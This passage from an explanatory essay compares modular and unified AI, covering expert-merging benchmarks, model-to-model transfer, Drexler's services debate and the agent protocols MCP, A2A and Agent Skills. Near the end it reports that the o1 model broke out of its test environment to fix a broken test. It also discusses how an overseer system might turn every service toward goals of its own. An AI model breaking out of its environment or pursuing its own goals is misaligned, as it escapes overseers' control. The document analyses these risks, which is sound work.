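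Morrison and colleagues compared BAR with six alternatives on 19 tests in seven categories. One alternative, an earlier method called BTX, trains whole models independently and then turns them into experts under a router. Another, continued training, trains the original chat model further on the new material, without mid-training.

| Method | Overall | Chat | Maths | Code | Tool use | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
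| Original chat model | 31.3 | 48.9 | 23.6 | 11.8 | 25.3 | 51.3 |
| BAR | 49.1 | 38.7 | 56.2 | 49.9 | 45.6 | 94.0 |
| Retraining with mid-training | 50.5 | 43.2 | 55.9 | 59.6 | 45.9 | 90.4 |
| Retraining, post-training only | 47.8 | 43.9 | 48.7 | 43.6 | 45.3 | 92.8 |
| BTX | 46.7 | 36.4 | 62.1 | 32.1 | 47.9 | 93.9 |
| Continued training | 45.3 | 38.8 | 45.0 | 42.9 | 40.9 | 93.1 |
| Weight merging without mid-training | 36.9 | 42.6 | 32.9 | 25.1 | 19.7 | 78.5 |
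| Weight merging after mid-training | 6.5 | 5.9 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 19.7 | 9.1 |

The overall score also includes knowledge and reasoning, where BAR and full retraining differed by less than 1.5 points. Plain merging, shown in the last row, averaged the models and produced one that was nearly useless, probably because mid-training had taken them too far from their common ancestor.

BAR scored 1.4 points below full retraining on the seven-category average. Almost all of this gap came from code, where BAR trailed by 9.7 points, while its lead in safety and knowledge roughly cancelled its deficit in chat and reasoning. The code expert scored 50.4 before the merger and the combined model scored 49.9, so merging did very little damage. The isolated code expert was already worse at code than the jointly trained model. Perhaps code benefits from training alongside mathematics and other subjects, or perhaps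 the frozen layers held the expert back during mid-training. The experiment doesn't show which explanation is right, but the first would support the unified forecast, because it would mean that some abilities develop better when trained together.

Training BAR's safety expert separately improved safety. In an ordinary pipeline, safety training comes early, and later reinforcement learning on mathematics and code can weaken it. BAR's safety expert never goes through that later training.

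BAR needed a much larger system to come close to the retrained model's performance, because it has five sets of feed-forward layers and normally runs all of them, whereas the retrained model has one. Morrison and colleagues say their method adds abilities without degrading existing ones, but the chat score fell from 48.9 in the original model to 38.7. Full retraining also lowered the chat score, but only by about half as much.

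For people outside the original developer, what they can access may matter more than these comparisons. Full retraining requires an early version of the model and all of the mid-training data, which few of them have. They could more realistically use something like continued training or weight merging, and BAR outperformed both.

### What it costs to add abilities one at a time

Suppose that training on one domain takes one unit of compute and a developer adds five domains, one at a time. If the developer retrains on every domain so far with each addition, the first takes 1 unit, the second 2 and so on, for a total of 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 = 15 units. With separate modules, each addition takes 1 unit plus a little router training, so the total is slightly more than 5 units. In general, n domains take n(n + 1)/2 units with full retraining and about n with separate modules, so ten domains would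 take 55 units or about 10.

Upgrading one of five modules takes a fifth as much training as upgrading all five. When Morrison and colleagues replaced an older code expert, the combined model's code score rose by 16.5 points, while its scores in mathematics, tool use and safety changed by less than half a point.

The savings disappear if a developer adds all five domains at once, which takes 5 units either way. A BAR expert also takes somewhat more compute to train than the example assumes, because the anchor runs alongside it. Even if each expert took twice as much, five would take 10 units, still less than 15. Replacing the anchor currently requires retraining every expert, so a developer who often changes the base model would lose much of the benefit.

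Running costs also matter because they grow with each expert. BAR scored 48.2 with four of its five experts active per token, but 38.8 with two. A company that answers billions of requests might pay for retraining to get a smaller model, while a consortium of hospitals with modest traffic might choose the modules.

### Translating between models

If two models do not share a common base, their weights are not directly comparable, and transfer needs some kind of translation. The usual approach is to give both models the same inputs, record their activations (the numbers that pass between layers), and fit a map from one model's activations to the other's. In a version of this called stitching, a small connecting layer joins the early part of one network to the later part of another.

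In *GRAFT*, Dinh, Liu and colleagues (2026) used a map of this kind to move LoRA adapters from Qwen2.5, a language model, to Qwen2.5-VL, a related model that also handles images. An adapter consists of two thin matrices, one that takes in a layer's activations and one that produces a correction. The researchers ran the same text through both models and calculated the matrix T that best turns Qwen2.5-VL's activations into Qwen2.5's. Placing T in front of the adapter's first matrix gives the adapter roughly the input it was trained on. One T per group of layers works for every adapter moved between these two models.

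Dinh and colleagues then trained the translated adapters further on ten text tasks. Average accuracy was 83.3%, against 82.2% for adapters that started from random values. In a direct comparison, translating an adapter gave 0.66 points more than copying it unchanged. These gains are modest, even though the conditions were favourable. Qwen2.5-VL is built on Qwen2.5, and the tasks were chosen to resemble what the old adapters could do. The method also requires the two models to have matching layers and to split text into tokens the same way. A model from another family, such as Llama, meets neither requirement by default.

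Park and Cho (2026), in *Platonic Task Arithmetic*, went further and moved abilities between image classifiers of different origin. They first confirmed that raw weight changes don't transfer. Copying a task vector into a separately trained model with the same architecture left accuracy almost unchanged, at 56.71% compared with 56.73% without it.

Their alternative describes how training changed a model's behaviour. These classifiers score how well a picture matches a phrase, such as "a photo of a forest". Park and Cho took a fixed set of pictures and phrases, scored every pair before and after fine-tuning, and recorded the differences in a table. Any model of this type can produce such a table, whatever its internal structure. They then calculated a change to the last layer of a different model that would shift its scores in the same way. This transfer requires the pictures and the category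 names, but not the correct answers.

In a large test with six families of models, each receiving model took on two tasks from two other models. It gained 18.1 points on one and 11.6 on the other, which were 80% and 74% of what the model achieved with tables from its own fine-tuning. A table of random numbers made the model far worse, so the gains came from the information in the tables. The method also worked on models that match sounds with text, though the gains were only about two points.

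This is good evidence that unrelated models can learn a task in partly similar ways, even though their weights have nothing in common. Yudkowsky's claim about incompatible codes seems right about the weights and too strong about what the weights do. But matching pictures to short phrases is very different from writing software, and it isn't obvious what fixed table could capture coding ability. Two of the eight tasks, recognising car models and classifying scenes, barely transferred.

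### Learning from another model's outputs

Distillation needs no translation, because one model (the student) learns only from the outputs of another (the teacher). In the simplest form, the teacher writes answers and the student learns to predict them word by word, as it would with human text. *Stepwise-Querying* (2026) does this using only the text of solutions from two Chinese models, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GLM-5.2.

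The student can learn more if it sees the probabilities the teacher gives to each possible next token. A common measure of how far the two disagree is:

Σ p(v) log(p(v)/q(v))

where p(v) is the student's probability for token v, q(v) is the teacher's, and the sum runs over the vocabulary. Suppose only two tokens are possible. If the student rates them 50% and 50% while the teacher rates them 90% and 10%, the disagreement is about 0.51, and it falls to zero as the student comes to agree. The comparison is simplest when both models use the same vocabulary.

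It also matters whether the student or the teacher writes the training text. *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) explains that a student trained only on its teacher's answers never gets help with its own mistakes. When it later makes an error partway through an answer, it faces a situation its training never covered. In on-policy distillation, the student writes the answer and the teacher supplies its own probabilities at every step, including the steps after an error.

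Large developers now use this method to combine separately trained specialist models. The *Solar Open 2* team trained twelve, each with 250 billion weights, and distilled them into one model. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes training separate experts in subjects such as mathematics, coding and agent tasks, then combining them into a single model. *Motif 3* (2026) reports seven specialists, and *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) reports two, one for agent tasks and one for helpfulness and safety.

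Separate training also works at sizes far beyond BAR's 7 billion weights, but in these cases the separation is temporary. Nobody can remove the mathematics specialist from the finished model or sell it as a part. These developers divide up the work of training, in line with the component forecast, but still deliver a unified system.

*Branch and Consolidate* (Liang, Qu and colleagues, 2026) measured how much of the specialists' gain survives this last step. The researchers trained six specialists from one model with 35 billion weights. In their own subjects, the specialists beat the starting model by an average of 3.57 points. The best weight-merging method recovered 42.3% of that gain, training on the specialists' written answers recovered 10.7%, and the researchers' own version of on-policy distillation recovered 97.0%.

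The recipe first averages the weights of the starting model and all six specialists, and the student starts from this average. The averaged model is not good on its own, but its predictions are closer to every specialist's than the starting model's are, which makes it easier for the student to learn from them. The student then trains on questions that a specialist could answer but the starting model could not. Each specialist counts equally, however long its answers are, and a frozen copy of the averaged model is used to keep the student from drifting. Starting the student from the original model instead of the average cut recovery at the main stage from 91.3% to 71.4%.

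A shared origin still matters, even for a method that appears to need only outputs. All six specialists shared the student's architecture and starting weights, and Liang and colleagues leave other combinations to future work. *Strong Starts, Simple Recipes* (2026) likewise attributes the ease of combining its five specialists to their common base, which gives them the same architecture and vocabulary. Models with a common base can also diverge during training. *No Pain, More Gain* (2026) reports that a student learned from a finance specialist trained by reinforcement learning but struggled to learn from tool-use and medical specialists trained on example answers.

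Distillation from written text has the fewest requirements, so developers can also use it to catch up with a rival. But whatever the student model learns becomes part of its own weights.

### A shared ancestor or a common reference

Parts of separately trained models fit together when the models share an ancestor or when their makers have given them a common reference. Task vectors depend on ancestry alone, and they stop working when training moves the models too far from their base. FlexOlmo and BAR add a frozen model that every contributor trains against. Park and Cho's models had no common ancestor, so they used the same pictures and phrases as a reference for every model. None of these experiments moved an ability between unrelated large language models without further training.

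If this pattern lasts, reusable parts made of weights will probably come in families, each built around one base model that someone has to supply and keep stable. An expert built for FlexOlmo's public model will not work with a rival's base model, and it may not work with the next version of FlexOlmo.

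## A collection of services or one general agent

People can combine AI systems by having separate programs pass each other text, images or requests, without moving anything between their weights. Eric Drexler has long argued that such combinations could do everything people want from advanced AI, a prospect he called Comprehensive AI Services in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). An AI service is a system that delivers a bounded result with bounded resources in bounded time, for example by translating a document or designing a bridge within a budget. A collection of services is comprehensive if it can do any task people can, at least as well as they do.

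Writers on the risks of advanced AI had mostly imagined something else, a single artificial general intelligence (AGI). This would be an agent that could learn nearly any task, pursue lasting goals in the world and improve itself by rewriting its own design. Drexler's case that nobody needs such an agent rests on four premises:

1. AI research is a set of tasks, so people can automate it without a self-improving agent.
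2. Bounded services can together cover every task, including the task of making new services.
3. A general agent would then add no compelling value.
4. A collection of services need not pursue a goal of its own.

Drexler meant this partly as a forecast and partly as advice, since he thought services would be safer than one powerful agent. If AI companies ignored the advice, his forecast would be wrong, but the advice could still be sound.

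### Automating AI research piece by piece

In 1966 the mathematician I. J. Good suggested that machines able to design better machines would set off an "intelligence explosion". Later writers often pictured this as one agent repeatedly improving itself. Drexler accepts that AI could speed up AI research enormously, but sees no need for this to happen inside one system. AI research consists of human tasks, so if AI can eventually speed up every human task, it can eventually speed up all of AI research. The work on training algorithms, benchmarks, network designs and chips is only loosely connected, and none of it requires competence at everything. In 2019 researchers already had programs that tuned training settings and searched for better network designs, although people still had to define the range of options.

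Developers also usually train a system, freeze it and then release it, so a system need not keep learning while in use. Drexler compares such a system to a brilliant scientist who can no longer form lasting memories but can still solve hard problems. Central learning is also much faster and cheaper. If N self-driving cars pool their experience, they gather a given amount in 1/N of the time, and each car bears only 1/N of the training cost. A fleet of 100,000 cars in constant use would collect more than 11 years of driving experience every hour, far more than one car could collect from its own trips.

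Drexler expects highly capable services to exist before any self-improving agent. An agent good enough to improve itself would also be good enough to improve other AI systems. Its developers would have had weaker versions first and would naturally have used them for ordinary research.

It isn't clear how long services would stay ahead. In a discussion of AI safety researcher Rohin Shah's summary of the report, one participant asked what would stop someone from connecting a service that makes plans to one that carries them out, giving the pair internet access, and having a general agent almost as soon as the services existed. Shah thought the pair would differ from the agent Drexler had in mind, because nobody would have trained it as a whole towards one lasting goal, and people could inspect a plan before it was carried out. But he agreed that the difference did not clearly solve any major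 problem. Drexler wrote that services would make AGI easier to build, and that someone probably would build it unless others prevented them.

Drexler's predictions have held up well on the narrower question of how AI research speeds up. When he revisited the report in 2023, his examples of AI improving AI were language models that generate training data for other language models, and models whose feedback developers use in training. Neither requires a model to rewrite itself while it runs. But he had expected a varied set of specialised tools to do these jobs, whereas a single general model can write training code, produce data and grade results.

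### Covering every task with bounded services

In Drexler's model, making new services is itself a service. When a request arrives that no existing service can handle, a development service designs, trains and tests a new one. Drexler pictures all possible tasks as a space and the services as tiles that cover parts of it, with broader services as larger tiles. A gap is a task that no service can do yet. A development service can fill it, but the first request involves a long wait.

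The collection also has to find the right tile. Drexler suggests giving every task and every service an embedding, a list of numbers chosen so that similar things have similar lists. A common measure of how well a task t matches a service s is the cosine similarity:

similarity = (t · s) / (|t| |s|)

Here t · s multiplies the matching numbers and adds the results, while |t| and |s| correct for the overall size of the numbers in each list. Suppose the lists have only two numbers, one for language and one for chemistry, and a request to translate a chemical patent has the embedding (0.8, 0.6). A general translator at (1, 0) scores 0.8, and a service that plans laboratory work at (0, 1) scores 0.6. A specialist in translating chemical papers, at (0.6, 0.8), scores 0.96 and is chosen. Real embeddings have tens to thousands of numbers, but searching large collections of them is practical. Drexler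 cites an algorithm that finds 100 close matches among more than ten million embeddings in milliseconds.

But matching only finds a service for a task that somebody has already described. It doesn't split a large task into smaller ones or combine the results, and most objections to this premise concern those steps. Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher who had discussed the model with Drexler several times, agreed in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019) that services would probably replace people in most intellectually difficult jobs well before anyone built a single superhuman AGI. For example, a program might learn from court documents to imitate lawyers well enough for most cases without understanding the law as they do. But he doubted that services would stay competitive once such an AGI existed.

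One of his reasons was that people use mostly the same faculties for everything they do. If legal, medical and tutoring services all need to understand ordinary language and guess what people want, it would probably be more efficient to build those abilities once. A system that had them, and could also learn new tasks as quickly as people do, would not need retraining for each job. Ngo thought such a system would already be the kind of general agent that people were worried about.

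Drexler replies that a shared faculty can be a component. A driving system that learns only from roads will rarely see a child chase a ball, but it could use predictions from a model of human behaviour that has also learned from playgrounds. A system for theoretical physics could likewise call on a mathematics service instead of rediscovering the mathematics. This works well for a faculty with clear limits, such as mathematics, but less well for general understanding, because a component that supplied general understanding to every service would hold most of the collection's ability.

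Ngo also accepted that advanced AI might have modules, but doubted that they could compete if people had to specify, or even understand, what each module did and what passed between them. Neural networks already did better with learned representations than with ones people had designed. And if any module that does useful computation counts as a service, then each lobe of the human brain is a service, and a collection of services could be as dangerous as any other agent.

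Drexler wants people to control what information a service receives, how much computing it uses and whether it can change, but he doesn't require them to understand how it works inside. In correspondence with Shah, he also allowed that services could exchange lists of numbers that no human could read, and that developers could jointly fine-tune services that often worked together. Shah replied that the more closely developers integrated the services, the harder it would be to tell what information each one lacked, or to notice malicious behaviour. Joint fine-tuning would probably also make the services harder to replace, since each would adapt to the others. Drexler's concessions therefore protect the services' performance but weaken some of their other advantages.

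### Writing a long essay under both designs

Ngo's example of a task that doesn't split easily was the critique he was writing. Most of the time, he had to keep in mind an overall impression of Drexler's ideas, which came from conversations and essays, drew on a wide range of background knowledge, and changed often as he wrote. He couldn't see how separate services would share the work of understanding a high-level idea, or how a service that understood it would work with another that wrote essays.

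Suppose a client asks for a long critique of Drexler's report, which runs to about 200 pages. A general agent reads all of it and starts writing. While drafting a section on why companies might want general agents, it finds Drexler's admission that somebody will probably build them anyway. It changes the section, then corrects the introduction, which had overstated Drexler's confidence in his forecast. It can make both changes because it has access to the whole report and draft as it writes.

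In a simple collection of services, one set would summarise the chapters, a planning service would write an outline from the summaries, another set would draft a section each, and an editing service would join the drafts. Suppose the summary of the chapter on general agents includes its main claim, that they offer no compelling value, but omits the admission near the end. The service drafting the section on that subject then criticises Drexler for believing that nobody will build such agents. The editing service also has only the summaries, so it can't catch the error. Omitting the admission was reasonable when the summary was written, because it became important only once the critique took a particular line.

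Better services would make fewer mistakes like this. The drafting services could send questions back to the services that read the chapters, and the editing service could compare every section with every other. Ten sections would require 45 comparisons, and changing any one section would require nine new ones. Alternatively, every service could receive the full report and the full draft. But to use them well, each service would have to understand the whole argument, so it would have to be nearly as capable as the single agent.

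The central dilemma in Ngo's critique is that weak services are hard to combine into something that can compete with a unified agent, while powerful services are hard to make safe individually.

Dividing the work may be worthwhile even if every service is equally capable. A critic that did not write the draft and is told only to check its claims against Drexler's text could find errors the writer missed. Drexler later proposed this kind of arrangement, which he calls an open agency. Some models propose plans, others criticise and compare them, people choose a plan with the models' help, and further agents carry it out within a schedule and a budget. Drexler stresses that "division of labor does not imply division of competence", so large general models could fill any or all of the roles.

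An open agency could write the essay fairly well. Several copies of a general model would each read the report and propose an outline, critics would compare the outlines, one copy would write the entire draft, and others would check it. This keeps the overall understanding in one place during the writing. It also means giving up the idea that narrow services, each understanding only a piece of the essay, could produce it. Ngo seems to have been right about narrow services, although his example doesn't rule out a useful division of roles. Experiments on teams of agents can measure how much such a division helps or hurts in practice.

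Drexler thinks a single agent may be efficient and unproblematic for playing a board game or driving a car, where one person would do the job and decisions follow each other quickly. The open agency model fits better where people would already use an organisation, as in building a factory or developing a drug. Writing a long essay falls somewhere between the two, since one person usually does it but often benefits from an editor.

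### Training a whole system on its final result

Much of the discussion under Shah's summary was about end-to-end training, which means training a whole system on its final result. A company could build a speech translator from a speech recogniser, a text translator and an artificial voice, each trained on its own examples. In a simple version, the recogniser's training would penalise a mistake in a filler word as much as a mistake in a name. If the company instead trained all three parts together on the quality of the final translation, mistakes that spoiled the translation would change the recogniser's weights more than mistakes that made no difference to it.

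Shah claimed that for any task, given enough data, computing power and model size, an opaque, well-integrated system would outperform a collection of modular services. His main evidence was that end-to-end training had produced large gains in computer vision and language, and seemed to be doing the same in robotics. He also mentioned that people's intuitive understanding of each other is far better than psychologists' explicit theories. But he expected modular systems to cope better with unfamiliar situations, and to arrive first because they need less computing power.

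Drexler responds in section 17 of the report that end-to-end training is powerful but does not lead to one system for everything. Driving a car, holding a witty conversation and doing AI research have different inputs, outputs and measures of success. A developer can train a system end to end on each task, but Drexler asks what it would mean to train one that way on all of them at once. He expects better results from a general system that draws on separate resources for vehicle dynamics, road behaviour and conversation. In his correspondence with Shah, he added that direct links between abilities such as organic synthesis and ancient Greek were likely to be sparse.

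Drexler also cites a translation network as evidence that labour divides naturally. Its thousands of small experts came to specialise without anyone assigning them subjects. But specialised parts need not be separable. When Wang and colleagues later removed most of the experts from an ordinary mixture-of-experts model, the remaining experts performed much worse than the full model.

OpenAI published its first paper on the language model GPT-2 a month after Drexler's report. Models of this kind are trained to predict the next fragment of text, which was an answer to his question about what to train a general system on. Text prediction is one task with one measure of error, but it covers translation, chemistry, programming and conversation, because people write about all of them. Developers no longer had to choose between training a separate end-to-end system for each ability and giving up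 end-to-end training. Drexler's reply in section 17 was reasonable for the systems of 2019, but it has held up less well than any other part of his case.

He may still be right that some abilities have little to do with each other. Morrison and colleagues found that training separate experts worked about as well as joint training for mathematics and tool use, but did nearly ten points worse for code. Links between abilities probably vary a great deal, and nobody can settle how sparse they are just by thinking about the subjects. A commenter under the summary proposed testing this directly by connecting the inner layers of two networks with different tasks, such as a video game and Greek translation, and seeing whether training strengthened the connections.

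Two years later, Shah restated his claim in a form that seems more accurate. He wrote that people at any given time use structured systems for the most complex tasks. As data, computing and model size grow, end-to-end systems take over those tasks, and people use new structures to attempt harder ones. The 10,000 agents that worked on the Navier–Stokes problem fit this description, because OpenAI needed an elaborate structure for a very hard problem but ran every agent on the same general model.

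### One general model under many services

The AI researcher Matthew Barnett proposed an amendment to Drexler's model in 2023. He had taken the report to describe a world in which developers train a new model from scratch for each task, starting with the tasks that are cheapest to automate. This made sense in 2018, when training was cheap enough. But once good performance requires an enormous training run, repeating the run for every task wastes most of the computing, and it is far cheaper to train one general model and adapt it.

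Barnett illustrated this with invented figures. Suppose automating any one task from scratch costs $1 trillion. Alternatively, a general model costs $999 billion, and adapting it to each task costs another $1 billion. In billions of dollars, the costs for n tasks are:

separate training = 1,000n

shared model = 999 + n

For one task, the two approaches cost the same. For 100 tasks, separate training costs $100 trillion and the shared model costs about $1.1 trillion. These invented numbers exaggerate the contrast, but the shared model is cheaper whenever most of what a system needs to learn is common to many tasks.

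The amendment changes the expected pace of automation. If each task needs its own expensive project, automation spreads gradually from one job to the next. If most of the cost lies in a general model, little is automated until someone has paid for that model, and then many jobs become cheap to automate at about the same time. Barnett also expected that only a few companies could afford the best general models. A flaw in one of these models could carry over to every service that others build on it.

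He still expected services to specialise, because very general models cost more to run. A company might want the most general model available to do the work of a chief executive. For translation, it could use a much smaller model, which developers could make by adapting a general model and then compressing it.

Barnett's amendment supports Drexler's claim that a collection of services can cover a very wide range of tasks, but for a different reason. Drexler emphasised the coordination of many specialised competencies, whereas in the amended version most of the competence comes from one large component that the services share. The component forecast describes fairly well how people use such a collection, since they can swap the prompts, tools, adapted versions and even the general model. The unified forecast better describes where the ability comes from, because developers train most of it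 jointly.

Drexler accepted much of this when he reviewed his report later in 2023. He wrote that he had envisioned specialised systems providing specialised services, whereas language models showed that one general technology could translate, summarise, write code and answer medical questions. He took this as a friendly correction because he thought generality makes specialisation easier. Developers can specialise a general model by fine-tuning it or merely by prompting it.

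Neither version of the model requires many owners, because the argument is about how people organise AI systems, and a single company could organise all of them. One commenter remembered Drexler saying he could easily imagine the entire collection of services on one floor of the AI company DeepMind's building.

### Whether anyone would still want a general agent

Drexler argues that people value AI for what it does, and that no single job requires every ability. A general agent would need all the services' abilities and a way to coordinate them. Putting everything inside one system would hide this complexity without reducing it. Separate services also make it easier to get competing proposals, independent reviews and adversarial tests.

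The writer Gwern Branwen had already argued against a related idea from Holden Karnofsky, who then ran a charity evaluator. Karnofsky had suggested that advanced AI could work like Google Maps, which shows the best route but leaves the driving to the user. Branwen's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* calls such systems tools and gives two reasons why agents outcompete them.

The economic reason is that people are slow. Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, gives the overall gain from speeding up one part of a process:

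speed-up = 1 / (h + (1 − h)/k)

Here h is the share of the original time that a person takes, and k is how many times faster the rest of the process becomes. If a person accounts for half of the delay in a trading system, making the software 10 times faster makes the whole process only 1.8 times faster, and no improvement in the software can make it more than twice as fast. As AI improves, companies gain more by removing the person. People can also start to make the results worse. In "advanced chess", where players use computers, people at first chose most of the moves themselves and later chose among the computers' suggestions. According to Branwen, by around 2007 victories increasingly came from human mistakes, sometimes slips of the mouse.

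Branwen's other reason is that agents can be more intelligent than tools. An agent can always behave like a tool by answering questions and doing nothing else, so the best agent can never be worse than the best tool. It can be better when actions help with thinking, such as choosing which data to learn from, how long to work on a problem or when to look something up. This argument applies to the best possible systems and assumes that the agent has enough data to learn when action doesn't help. It doesn't establish which system is cheaper to build or safer to use.

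Drexler's services, however, can act as well as give advice. They can drive cars and make trades, and some of them could choose training data or decide how much computing to spend on a problem. Branwen therefore makes a strong case against keeping people in every process, but a much weaker one against dividing a process among services.

Drexler expects people to keep control of strategy. He grants that AI will make fast tactical decisions, such as when to fire a defensive missile, because anyone who waits for a human to react will lose. Strategy leaves more time for thought, and an AI system that can make excellent decisions can also offer people excellent options. Leaders can also approve fast responses in advance, as American nuclear planners do.

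This reply seems right as long as carrying out a strategy takes much longer than approving it. Suppose a company spends one day approving a plan and 30 days carrying it out. Skipping the approval would save only about 3% of the time. If AI reduced the 30 days of work to one, approval would take half the total time, and the company would have a much stronger reason to skip it.

Ngo expected the pursuit of efficiency to displace people even from top jobs. A company has no reason to keep a chief executive who can't improve on one AI system's advice or on the way another carries it out. The narrow systems might then merge into one that makes the decisions itself, perhaps with an open-ended goal such as maximising shareholder value. Drexler agreed that this would be dangerous. In the report he predicts that senior decision makers will choose to keep their authority unless more powerful people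 remove them. That exception matters because shareholders could replace an executive who wants to stay.

General models have weakened the premise of no compelling value more than any of the others. That premise relied partly on the idea that AGI would require conceptual breakthroughs and much extra integration. But a general model already combines a wide range of abilities, and a harness can turn it into an agent by adding tools, memory and a loop. An agent that takes little extra work to build doesn't have to add much value to be worth building. Drexler acknowledged most of this in his 2023 revision. He still thought AI looked like a world of services, but he found that language models made general agents more directly accessible than he had expected, and he thought people would probably develop them. He said language models weakened his argument about complexity significantly, though not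 decisively.

Demand has also favoured agents. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, part of the If Anyone Builds It online companion to a book Yudkowsky co-wrote, says that AI companies are trying to make their systems more agentic because users want this and it makes business sense. It also argues that training AI systems to be more effective tends to make them behave more like agents, whether or not their developers want docile tools. One of its examples is o1, an OpenAI model that broke out of its test environment to fix a broken test. This showed unexpected initiative, but o1 was still working on its assigned task, so the example doesn't show that a bounded task will turn into a lasting goal.

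Habit may also matter. Ngo predicted that researchers would favour a single agent with goals even if another approach worked equally well, because people naturally think in terms of individuals. In 2023, Drexler likewise attributed this preference to inertia, the habit of imagining AI as a person, and the desire for bragging rights. He still knew of no persuasive argument that a powerful unitary agent would be more valuable than an equally capable organisation of task-focused agents. This claim is narrower than his original one, since it allows that the organisation's members may be general agents, and it is easier to defend.

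### An overseer with every service at its disposal

The remaining premise is that a collection of services need not have a goal of its own, even if some of the services are agents. Drexler compares the collection to an economy, which acquires resources and improves its technology without anyone giving it a plan. He also thinks that a service with a bounded task has little use for extra power. A translation system whose job ends with the current sentence gains nothing by acquiring more computers, and developers who optimise it for speed and cost will tend to remove anything that diverts it from translating.

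Ngo replied that something, which he called an overseer, has to combine the services when a new task comes in. It would need to understand the world broadly, make complex plans, and monitor them until they were complete. If training gave the overseer goals of its own, it could use every service in the collection to pursue them. Long-term goals seem much more plausible in a system that allocates resources over many years than in a translator.

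Ngo guessed that Drexler would also divide the overseer into bounded services, and the report does describe this. Some services would ask users what they want, others would select and configure systems, and others would supply resources or monitor quality, all with limits on cost and time. The disagreement is then again about whether a divided overseer could compete with a unified one. The essay example suggests that this would be difficult with narrow parts, because a good plan also depends on details whose importance may only become clear later. An open agency with general models in each role would be more competitive, but each model would have the broad understanding that worried Ngo.

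Today's orchestrators are modest versions of the overseer. They are often general models, as we would expect from Ngo's argument, but developers can still give them a fixed task and budget, as Drexler recommends.

Drexler now holds that intelligence is "a resource, not an entity". This comes from his *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, which Anthropic's Claude drafted from his earlier essays and he then edited. People can run the same frozen model in thousands of different roles, and he argues that this makes it more like a supply of ability than a creature. Evolution gave animals a drive to survive because those without one left no descendants, but developers select models for how well they do tasks, so a model can reason about survival without caring about it. He grants that people may build unified agents with lasting goals, and that such agents would have reasons to seek resources and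 protect themselves. But he thinks this depends on how people design and use AI, not on intelligence itself.

General models are evidence that this is possible, since the same weights can act as a translator for one user and a critic for another, with no lasting aim connecting the two jobs. They give less reason to think it is likely. Drexler noted in 2023 that language models can readily play characters, including characters who want to conquer the world, and that playing such a character may amount to becoming an agent with its goals. A user can also give a general model a long-term objective, a memory and a set of tools. How a collection of services behaves as a whole depends on its prompts, its training and the incentives of the people who run it. In his report, Drexler calls for more research on how services might come to act like an agent without anyone intending it.

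## Tools, skills and protocols that agents can share

Trained modules usually work only with the family of models they came from. Tools, written instructions and messages between agents are outside the weights, so any model that can read text and write well-formed requests can use them. Each has an open standard: the Model Context Protocol (MCP) for connecting agents to tools, Agent Skills for packaging instructions, and Agent2Agent (A2A) for handing tasks from one agent to another.

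A standard interface between agents and tools reduces the number of connectors programmers have to write. If ten agents use the same fifty tools and every pairing needs its own code, that takes 500 connectors. With a standard interface, each agent and each tool needs only one, for a total of 60.

### How the standards work

An MCP server is a program that offers tools, such as a search of a company's files. The harness sends the server a `tools/list` request, and the server returns each tool's name, the inputs it accepts and usually a plain-language description. The harness adds this list to the model's input. To use a tool, the model writes the tool's name and inputs, which the harness sends to the server in a `tools/call` request. In an example from the Model Context Protocol (2026) project's July release notes, the tool is `search` and the input is "otters". The server runs the search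 and returns the results, which the model reads before choosing its next step. Under the draft Model Context Protocol specification, a server that receives a date in the wrong format should return an explanation of the mistake so that the model can try again.

A2A lets one agent delegate work to another without seeing the other's model, memory or tools. In the process that *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026) describes, each agent publishes an agent card, a file at a fixed web address that lists what the agent can do, how to reach it and how to log in. Another agent reads the card and sends a message. The receiving agent can answer immediately or open a task, which has an ID and a state such as "working", "input required" or "completed". The task's output, such as a document, is called an artifact.

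A skill is a folder containing a text file called SKILL.md, with a name, a description and instructions. The folder can also hold scripts, templates and reference documents. According to the Agent Skills website, an agent initially loads only the names and descriptions. When a task matches a description, the agent reads the full instructions and follows them, opening the other files as needed. This saves space in the model's input. *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found that the instructions had a median length of about 1,200 tokens, so loading a hundred skills of that length in full would take about 120,000 tokens.

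### One request from start to finish

Suppose a sales manager asks an AI assistant to prepare a briefing for tomorrow's client meeting and plan the drive there.

1. When the assistant started, its harness loaded the names and descriptions of its skills, along with lists of tools from the company's calendar and email servers.
2. The model notices that the request matches a skill called "client briefing" and reads the full instructions. They tell it to start with the calendar, look for unanswered questions from the client and use a template in the skill's folder.
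3. The model asks for tomorrow's meetings. The harness sends the request to the calendar server, which checks that the manager has access and returns the time and address. The model searches the manager's email in the same way.
4. For the drive, the harness reads the card of a travel company's agent and sends it the two addresses. That agent opens a task, then marks it "input required" because it needs to know whether to avoid toll roads. The assistant asks the manager and sends the answer with the task's number. The travel agent returns a route and marks the task "completed".
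5. The model writes the briefing and tries to email it to two colleagues. The email server asks for confirmation, the manager approves, and the harness repeats the call with the approval attached.

The assistant has no way to detect whether the travel agent used MCP to consult a map. The calendar, the skill, the travel agent and the model are all reusable components, because the company could replace any of them without rebuilding the rest, and other companies could use them too. The model still does most of the work that requires judgement, including matching the request to the skill, choosing the searches and selecting what goes in the briefing.

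### Who governs the standards and how widely people use them

Anthropic released MCP in November 2024, and in December 2025 the protocol moved to the new Agentic AI Foundation, part of the non-profit Linux Foundation. The new foundation's board decides on budgets, members and new projects, while MCP's maintainers keep control of its technical direction (Model Context Protocol, 2025). Google launched A2A in April 2025 and gave it to the Linux Foundation two months later. A2A joined MCP at the Agentic AI Foundation in August 2026 (Agentic AI Foundation, *A2A joins AAIF’s open agentic stack*, 2026). By October that foundation had 305 member organisations (Agentic AI Foundation, 2026).

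Anthropic also developed the skills format and released it as an open standard. Willison (2025) guessed in *Agent Skills* that the format might end up at the foundation too, but the foundation's August 2026 project list did not include it.

Open governance keeps any one company from controlling a protocol, but each company still controls the services it offers through that protocol. The travel company, for example, could raise its prices or cut off the assistant.

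Use of MCP has grown quickly. *Two Years of MCP Builders* (Soria Parra and Delimarsky, 2026) reports more than 700 million downloads of MCP's software kits in the 30 days to November 23, 2026, up from about 90 million a month a year earlier. Downloads are a poor guide to the number of users, because automated systems often download the same package repeatedly. Tool calls are more informative. The Agentic AI Foundation's *MCP Usage Surged as the Protocol Went Stateless* (2026) reports that ChatGPT users' MCP calls in August were 98 times their January level, although it doesn't give the January number. At Honeycomb, which helps engineers monitor software, agents make nearly 20% of monthly interactive queries.

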